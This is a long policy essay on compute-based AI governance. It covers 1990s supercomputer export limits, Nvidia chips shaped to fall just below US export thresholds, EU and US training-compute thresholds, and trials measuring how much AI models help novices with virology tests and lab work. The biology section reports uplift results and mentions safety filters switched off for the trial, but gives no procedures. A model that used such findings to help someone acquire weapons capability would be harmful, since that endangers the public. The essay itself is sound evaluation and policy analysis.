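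GAO was right about the law, but a military assessment alone could not have produced a workable limit, because a dangerous computer that anyone can buy is impossible to control. How easy the computers were to buy was disputed. Goodman and colleagues argued that small computers sold in the thousands through resellers would inevitably leak to countries of concern, and that owners could upgrade them without anybody noticing. GAO objected in 1998 that they had not measured any of this, and found that Russia and China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. But the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office in charge of the controls, later confirmed that computers above 2,000 MTOPS had become widely available by 1997, as Goodman and colleagues had predicted.

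By 2002 the limit mainly separated rare computers from common ones. That made it easier to enforce, but computers above it were not necessarily more dangerous than those below.

### Clusters

A buyer who could not get one fast computer could link many slower ones into a cluster and divide the work among them. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. That was two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. GAO called the controls ineffective because they applied to individual machines.

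Government and industry experts also told GAO that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or move it between processors. At a meeting in December 1997, experts had found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. This was a relatively small error, because the limits rose by the same factor in about 15 months. Clusters were a more serious problem, because even a perfect rating of each machine would not have shown what a buyer could do with a hundred of them linked together.

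But the figure of 70,000 MTOPS probably overstates how well clusters performed. GAO warned that adding up the machines' ratings is inaccurate, because dividing the work and exchanging results takes time. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Clusters worked well for trying every possible key to a code, since each machine can work through its own share of the keys alone. They did poorly at weather forecasting, where each part of the calculation constantly depends on results from the others.

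In 2000, GAO cited clusters of linked computers as proof that the controls didn't work. In 2002, it objected that a higher limit would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build themselves. Each argument is reasonable for different computing jobs, and comparing MTOPS ratings could not settle the disagreement.

In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops. The United States adopted the new measure in 2006. It counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. That suits scientific simulation, but developers train AI models mostly with 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, which the measure does not count.

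### AI chips designed to pass

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of AI chips to China, mainly to slow the development of AI for military use. It needed a measure that counted short numbers, and settled on what the rules now call total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bit length}$$

Nvidia's H100, for example, can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832.

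| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it reached 4,800 TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Unlike MTOPS, this rule accounted for how well processors work together. But because a chip had to reach both limits, Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by slowing its chips' links to 400 gigabytes per second without reducing their computing speed. It sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

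In October 2023 the government dropped the link condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to restrict a chip. It also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a large one. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping less powerful chips, starting at 2,400 TPP for most densities. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368, just below that threshold.

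The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, the official measure, but it reads from memory faster. Memory speed matters for running a finished model because the chip has to read the whole model from memory to generate each token (a word or part of a word) for a single user. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so with a 70-gigabyte model it can generate at most 57 tokens a second, compared with at most 48 for the H100. The H20 is therefore better at this task, although it is much worse at training.

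The US government recognised the problem in April 2025, when it required licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, along with any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. In July it said it would grant the licences, although the chip had not changed, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

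### The H200 and the current rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP and more than three times the 2023 limit. The January 2026 rule kept the limit but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications. FOX Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, a ban on military use, a 25% fee, and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold in the United States.

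The rule applies to chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Including memory bandwidth corrects the mistake that made the H20 possible. However, AMD's MI325X chip has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, so officials seem to have again drawn the line just above an existing product.

Nvidia delivered few H200 chips to China even after the US allowed their sale. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had told some companies they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances. In July 2026, Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* reported that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. An analyst who estimated China's computing power from what US law allowed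 would have been badly wrong.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The Commerce Department released a rule to address this on 16 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters will need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had revived country tiers but which the government never enforced.

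The limit on rented computing is low. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, which the largest training runs probably passed in 2025. The rule also adds up linked data centres, so a company can't stay under the limit by spreading one cluster over several buildings. It could still rent a little less than the limit in each of many unconnected places. That would be of little use for training one large model, but it would be enough to run many copies of a finished one.

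### Then and now

Counting total computing power is the most important improvement on the 1990s rules, when officials rated each machine separately and buyers linked them afterwards. The density limit has a similar purpose. Both are easier to enforce than computer controls were in 2000, because only a few companies can design and manufacture competitive AI chips, whereas clusters then used ordinary parts from all over the world.

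The chips are also still fairly rare. The 4,800 limit has been in place since 2022, while the civilian limit of 1996 quadrupled in less than five years. But the old problem could return. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scored about 5,300 in 2022, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. If ordinary gaming cards keep improving, the government will have to either raise the limit or try to control a consumer product.

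The case that users need the controlled hardware is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Nobody has trained a leading AI model on anything like a mechanical calculator, and China clearly has the engineers to use whatever chips it gets. (How well training compute indicates a dangerous model is a separate question, which matters for laws that regulate the models themselves.)

Designing products around the limit is mostly a new problem. Computer makers in the 1990s usually lobbied for a higher limit, and a letter from an industry group prompted the 2002 increase. Nvidia also lobbied, but it redesigned its chips within months of each rule as well. Goodhart's law applies here because Nvidia knows the formula and has the skill to design chips that keep whatever the formula leaves out. Regulators have corrected their measures faster than before, taking one year for the links and about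 18 months for the H20's memory, compared with 15 years for MTOPS.

Officials still can't see what a computer is doing. In the 1990s they could ask to visit an exported computer, but a Chinese company can now rent a chip in Malaysia without bringing it into China, and the user may be a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. The November rule requires data centres and chip exporters to find out who ultimately owns their customers, so the reliability of its 12 million TPP limit will depend on those checks.

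## Training compute as a legal test for dangerous AI models

Export controls limit how much a chip can compute in a second, while laws on AI models set thresholds for the total compute used in training. A developer whose model passes a threshold takes on extra duties. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so 1,000 of them would need about a year to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in European law.

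### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for models with "systemic risk". These are mainly models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among them. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

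The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. In the same notice, the developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk. If the challenge fails, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Amendments in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but not these rules, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

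The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. It does not appear to have designated any model so far. It appointed the panel only in June 2026, and its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from late November, mentions first enforcement actions and questions to OpenAI and Anthropic but no designation.

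American thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold. Developers of models above it must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26. In California the number is part of the definition of a frontier model, so developers can't argue for exempting a model above it, and officials can't extend the law to a dangerous model below it.

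Europe's threshold is under more pressure to change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that experts and EU governments had asked for an update. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note had listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities.

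### The case for a crude filter

According to Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, the Act's thresholds "should be strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. Heim and Koessler make the most careful case for compute, but they call it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They still think it is the best way available to decide which models deserve a closer look.

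More training compute generally produces a more capable model. Researchers have measured scaling laws that relate compute to a model's error on its training task, and lower error tends to go with better abilities. A developer can estimate the compute for a run before it starts, but can't test the model until it exists or count its users until it is released. A company that rents out the chips can check the amount of compute without seeing the developer's secrets. Because compute is expensive, a compute threshold mostly exempts small companies.

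Staying under the limit also costs the developer something. Nvidia met the 2022 export rule without giving up any computing speed, but a developer who trains with less compute and the same methods gets a weaker model, which is presumably less dangerous too. (Most of the criticism below is about developers who don't use the same methods.)

Heim and Koessler therefore want training compute to determine only which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results should then determine which safeguards are necessary. They would accept precautionary safeguards above the threshold if developers could drop them once tests showed they weren't needed. The European rules are fairly close to this. California's rules don't allow an appeal, but they mostly require developers to disclose information, so a false positive does limited damage.

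The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to work. For example, Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), was outperformed within a year by smaller models such as Meta's Llama 3 8B.

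The two models differ less in training compute than in size. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Llama 3 8B had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so it took about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction in seven months is still large, although Falcon was not an especially efficient model to begin with.

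Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They are right that an initial filter can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a final judgment, but that doesn't help if the errors grow every year. Hooker suggested a moving threshold, such as one covering a top percentile of each year's models. That would keep up with the industry, but a developer planning a training run couldn't be sure whether the law would apply, and advance notice is one of the main reasons to use compute.

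### Fitting capability to compute

To check whether compute tracks capability, researchers need a measure of capability that works for both weak and strong models. A single benchmark rarely covers that range, because early models all score zero if it is hard and recent models all get nearly full marks if it is easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) comb ­ines 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

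Their method gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and finds the values that best reproduce the known scores:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Two models that have never been run on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks, just as chess ratings can compare players who have never played each other.

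The scale has no natural zero, so the researchers set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. The original GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 88%.

A single capability score can't describe a model completely. Claude models tend to do better on a major coding benchmark than their overall score predicts, and worse on a test that uses images. The score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one test into two similar halves would double its weight, and the collection is weighted towards mathematics and reasoning. But for benchmarks with more than 25 results, the overall score explains an average of 71% of the variation.

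Ho and colleagues then relate capability to training compute, $F$:

$$C = k\ln F + b$$

Here $k$ is how much a given proportional increase in compute increases capability, and $b$, which earlier stood for a benchmark, now stands for the quality of the training methods. The estimate of $k$ is 0.168. It comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the models in each generation with the same methods. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 to capability. At the frontier, $b$ rises by about 0.30 a year.

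A thousandfold difference in compute corresponds to about 1.16 on this scale, slightly more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But a twofold difference corresponds to only 0.12, which developers gain from about five months of better methods. So compute separates large models from small ones quite well, but it is a poor guide to which of two leading models is more capable. The same problem, range restriction, made pilots' aptitude scores look useless among the best applicants.

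The compute used in training runs has grown about fourfold a year, which adds 0.23 a year to capability. The leading models improved by 0.55 a year in total, so more than half of their progress came from something other than the counted compute. This split depends heavily on $k$, though, and twelve Llama models are weak evidence for a rule about the whole industry.

### A fixed number and a moving capability

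If $b$ rises, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. The saving over one year is

$$e^{\Delta b/k} = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Ho and colleagues consider anything from 1 to 50 possible. For the models with the best methods, rather than the most capable models, their central estimate is 9 and the range is 3 to 40. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites published rates from 3 to 60. The rates compound, so these differences become enormous within a few years. The table starts with a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

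| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Time on one A100 at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 1,000 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 38 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 | 5 years |
| 10-fold | 10^22 | 1 year |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^19 | 41 hours |

The 60-fold annual rate in the bottom row can't be right for the last three years. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed to match it had fallen 60-fold a year, somebody could have trained an equally capable model in spring 2026 on a single old chip in about three and a half days. Nobody has come close to doing that.

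The 3-fold rate looks much more secure. China's DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. V3 was clearly the better model, so a sixfold saving in 21 months, or about threefold a year, is a minimum for this pair. (Some of the saving may have come from learning from other companies' models, which is a different thing from inventing better methods.)

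These figures are a reason to lower the threshold. Critics of the EU's figure, however, usually worry about the growing number of models above it, which is a reason to raise it. The two sides want the threshold to do different things. If it is meant to catch models with a particular dangerous capability, it should fall each year, because the compute needed for that capability falls. But the AI Act's main definition is relative to the most advanced models, and the compute used to train those has been rising fourfold a year. Starting from 10^25, three years of these trends would put the first threshold at 3.7 × 10^23 or lower and the second at 6.4 × 10^26, about 1,700 times higher.

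No single threshold can serve both purposes. Heim and Koessler give reasons to lower the threshold and reasons to raise it. The reasons to raise it include that a low threshold would eventually burden many small developers, and that society may learn to cope with capabilities that once looked frightening. The American government faced a similar choice in the 1990s with its export limits on computers, which were set in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), and it mostly raised them as commercial computers became faster.

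Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, needs an absolute threshold because his plan would ban training above a set amount of compute and keep large groups of chips in monitored data centres. As training became more efficient, governments would have to lower the limit and monitor ever smaller groups of chips, until the scheme broke down. He therefore also wants the option of restricting research into more efficient training. That would be drastic, but it follows from his premises, since a ban based on compute also has to control how much capability a given amount of compute can produce.

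### Why small developers may gain less

The calculations in the table assume that a rate measured on large models also holds for small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to doubt this. Earlier research estimated that pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period to see where the gain came from.

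They could not find most of the saving. Most of the inventions saved less than a factor of two each, and the combined saving over an older kind of model was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7-fold, so some of them overlapped. Even with generous allowances for inventions they did not test, the total for small models was below 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

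The rest of the gains seem to appear only with large amounts of compute. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a 2017 design that replaced the LSTM. In the experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. A change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text also helps more in large runs. When extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

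For a threshold, this means that better methods may save less as the compute needed for a capability falls. Suppose a capability takes 10^25 FLOP at first, and the compute needed falls tenfold in the first year, fivefold in the second and twofold in the third, because better methods help less at smaller scales. After three years the capability takes 10^23 FLOP, ten times as much as if the first year's rate had continued. Ho and colleagues make the same caveat about their estimate, since they had too little data to test whether the rate changes with scale.

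The finding is more reassuring about hobbyists than about companies. The experimental models had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023, so applying the results to large models is a long extrapolation. Everybody also uses transformers already, so a developer who trains at 10^23 FLOP in 2026 starts with that advantage. Experiments on inventions made before 2024 can't settle the question that matters now, which is whether the next improvements will also favour large training runs.

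### Compute outside the count

Pre-training made up 90–99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI law, according to a 2025 essay on compute metrics by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind. Since then, developers have found several other ways to use compute to improve a model, some of which are far more effective per operation than pre-training.

The largest change is reasoning training, in which a developer gives a finished language model problems to work through at length and rewards it for good answers. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with reasoning training. At its high setting, o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems, up from 50%. Epoch AI thinks the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though OpenAI has not published the figure.

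GPT-4o scores 1.77 on the capability scale and o1 scores 2.28. According to the fitted relation, OpenAI would have needed about 20 times as much compute to close that gap through more pre-training alone, but a regulator who adds up operations sees an increase of less than 10%.

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually took about 1% as much. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Their advice was sensible in 2024, but the compute used for reasoning training then grew about tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, it would go from a tenth of pre-training compute to matching it in four to seven months. The EU also counts later training, which is better than ignoring it. But it gives each operation of reasoning training the same weight as one of pre-training, although the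 reasoning operation may add much more capability.

In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" to imitate it. Regulators typically count only the compute used to train the student, so a student can gain abilities from a teacher above the threshold while staying well below it. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta has used distillation for its smaller Llama 4 models.

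Developers also use existing models to write training text. In an extreme case, Microsoft's phi-4, generating this synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The EU counts this compute, but the Biden order did not. Models now also filter other training data and build practice environments with tools and tasks, and it's much less clear how to count that work. Another omission is the reward model, a separate model that grades answers during training.

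A threshold based on training compute also misses improvements made after training, sometimes by another company. A reasoning model does better if its user lets it think longer, and a model with a web browser and a programming environment can do things it can't do without them. Epoch AI cites the example of Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's models access to files and other tools. The Commission can consider autonomy and tools when it designates a model, but only after someone has noticed the model.

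Despite these problems, Epoch AI does not reject compute thresholds. The most capable models will probably still come from the companies that spend the most, and developers can estimate their compute in advance. But it worries that a compute count will eventually fail even as a filter, because it covers a shrinking part of what makes models capable. Adjusting the threshold every year would not fix that, because two models with the same compute total could have very different abilities.

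### Newer models with less compute

Training runs have not grown steadily larger. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released about five months earlier. OpenAI has not confirmed the compute used for either model. GPT-5 scores well above GPT-4.5 on the capability scale (2.65 against 2.09), so ranking the two models by training compute puts them in the wrong order. If GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 operations to train and GPT-5 took fewer, which is possible, a US state law with that threshold would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

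Epoch AI thought compute had fallen because OpenAI could gain more from extra reasoning training on a smaller model than from a bigger model. It expected compute to start growing again with GPT-6. Training compute may therefore fall temporarily whenever developers find a new technique, until they start using large amounts of compute on that too. A legal trigger based on compute would still fail at a bad time, because capabilities are most likely to surprise people when a technique is new.

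The thresholds more clearly miss DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek built R1 and a related model, R1-Zero, by training V3 further on reasoning. This training raised R1-Zero's score on problems from an American mathematics competition from about 10% to 71%, and took about a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. Pre-training and reasoning training together used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of the EU's threshold and 4% of California's.

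Another European rule would not have covered the same step. According to the Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a different company had trained V3 into R1-Zero, it would have stayed under that limit. The rule protects thousands of companies that make small adjustments to existing models, but compute is a poor measure of how small an adjustment is.

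Moonshot, another Chinese company, reported a similar amount of training for its Kimi K2 in July 2025, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If Moonshot's training runs have since grown fourfold a year, its models of late 2026 would be slightly above the EU's threshold but far below 10^26.

### Chinese models and the role of distillation

Moonshot's newest models are close to the frontier. On 3 December 2026, Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Moonshot is based in China, which has much less computing power than the United States. In a 2025 survey of known AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found that about 75% of their total performance was in the United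 States and 15% was in China.

A three-month lag is not very different from what the fitted relation predicts for a fivefold compute disadvantage. With equal methods, a developer with a fifth of the compute would be about 0.27 lower in capability, and the frontier advances by that much in six months at 0.55 a year. The lowest and highest Llama estimates for $k$ give a range of four to seven months. So Chinese developers are doing better than their share of the chips suggests, perhaps by a few months.

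This comparison is rough. A country's total computing power includes chips used to serve customers, and is a poor measure of the size of any one training run. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Raschka compared publicly available models. American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the full gap is probably longer than three months.

American officials attribute much of the progress to distillation. The term normally means training a student model to imitate another model's internal outputs. An outside company can't see those outputs in a closed model, so in this dispute the term also covers sending the model many questions and training on its answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this on an "industrial scale". In November an American official told Reuters that Washington considered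 distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

We would expect a short, persistent lag if Chinese companies learn from each new American model soon after its release. A strong model's answers are also a cheap substitute for reasoning data that a developer would otherwise have to produce with its own chips, the resource Chinese companies lack most.

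But one would also expect a short lag from competent engineers who read the same research and have somewhat fewer chips. R1-Zero is good evidence of independent skill, because DeepSeek trained it on problems with checkable answers and not on another model's reasoning, although its starting point, V3, had learned from web pages that included text by other companies' models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier by Raschka's calculation, twice as far as Kimi. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips. It may have used little of that capacity for Ergo, but that is another reason not to infer a model's quality from its owner's computing power.

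Distillation is probably part of the explanation, but officials have not published good enough evidence to show that it is the main part. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of two similar models, one trained with a rival's answers and one without. Chinese companies are best placed to run this comparison but have little reason to publish the result.

If Chinese models depend mainly on distillation from American models, a dangerous capability should appear first in a model with a very large training run, and regulators who test that model would have some warning before cheaper copies arrive. If they depend mainly on good methods, the capability could appear first in a model below the compute threshold. To cover such copies, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also applied to models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million.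 Enforcing that rule requires knowing where a developer's training data came from, which is much harder for an outsider to check than the number of chips in a building.

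## Biology test scores and what novices can do in a laboratory

A developer whose model passes a compute threshold usually has to find out what the model can do. For biology, the cheapest and safest way is to ask it written questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties, according to an essay from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards that year because they could no longer rule out that a model might help someone with little scientific training make a biological weapon.

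### What the questions leave out

The questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the nonprofit SecureBio. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the test has 322 questions and that three dozen experts each answered part of it, so o3 did better than all but about two of them. A typical question describes an experiment gone wrong and lists several statements, and the test-taker must mark every true one.

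The experts averaged 22%, well above the 3% or so expected from random guessing. Each question had five statements to judge, and an expert who got four of them right received no credit.

These are good questions, and a textbook alone would not be enough to answer them. But the person who wrote each question had already noticed that something was wrong, decided which details mattered and described them in the right vocabulary. A novice in a laboratory has to do all of that before asking an AI model anything, and then has to carry out the answer by hand. (Hacking tests have much less of this problem, because no laboratory stands between the test and the deed.)

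OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, covers some of the missing work with 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw results from routine experiments. Earlier tests often used charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, which are tidier than what a working laboratory produces. In the new tasks, the model still starts only after someone else has done the experiment.

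### Novices with AI on written tasks

A model's high score does not show how much it can help a novice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, helped novices with eight sets of tasks that people can do at a computer. Ten people without a science background spent two months on written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks, usually one each.

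Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without AI and 22% for experts. They beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

In the study, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. The study's headline claim, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is based on an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so the benefit is unlikely to be due to chance.

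The comparison with experts is less reliable. Ten people is a tiny group, even if each worked both with and without AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers suspect that giving everybody the key scientific paper removed the need for AI to find the information. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is hard to interpret.

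Models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices who could consult several models scored 25%. The novices mostly seem to have made the results worse. The model's own score therefore overstated what novices could do with it, even on a written test.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

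The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions except safety training. They had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

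The five tasks together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and split the work into separate exercises, so no participant carried out the whole process. They counted three of the tasks as the core.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
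| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The P value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

People who succeeded at one hard task tended to succeed at the others. If success at assembling DNA and success at producing the virus had been unrelated, only about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the AI group would have managed both. Of those who produced the virus, five of nine in the internet group and four of 14 in the AI group completed all the core tasks. AI may have helped more people complete some of the core tasks without increasing the number who completed all of them, though the numbers are far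 too small to be sure.

Other evidence also suggests a modest benefit. The AI group learned to grow cells about six days sooner. Its success rate on that task was also higher, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the other group, and that difference was significant (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues made several such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one significant result is not very surprising.

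Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that takes the order of the steps into account gives a probability of 81–96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. These probabilities count any improvement, however small. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

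### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants on the assumption that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Only nine participants did, far fewer than expected, so the trial could easily have missed an important effect.

If AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The trial is decent evidence against a huge effect, but it provides little evidence about whether AI doubled the odds.

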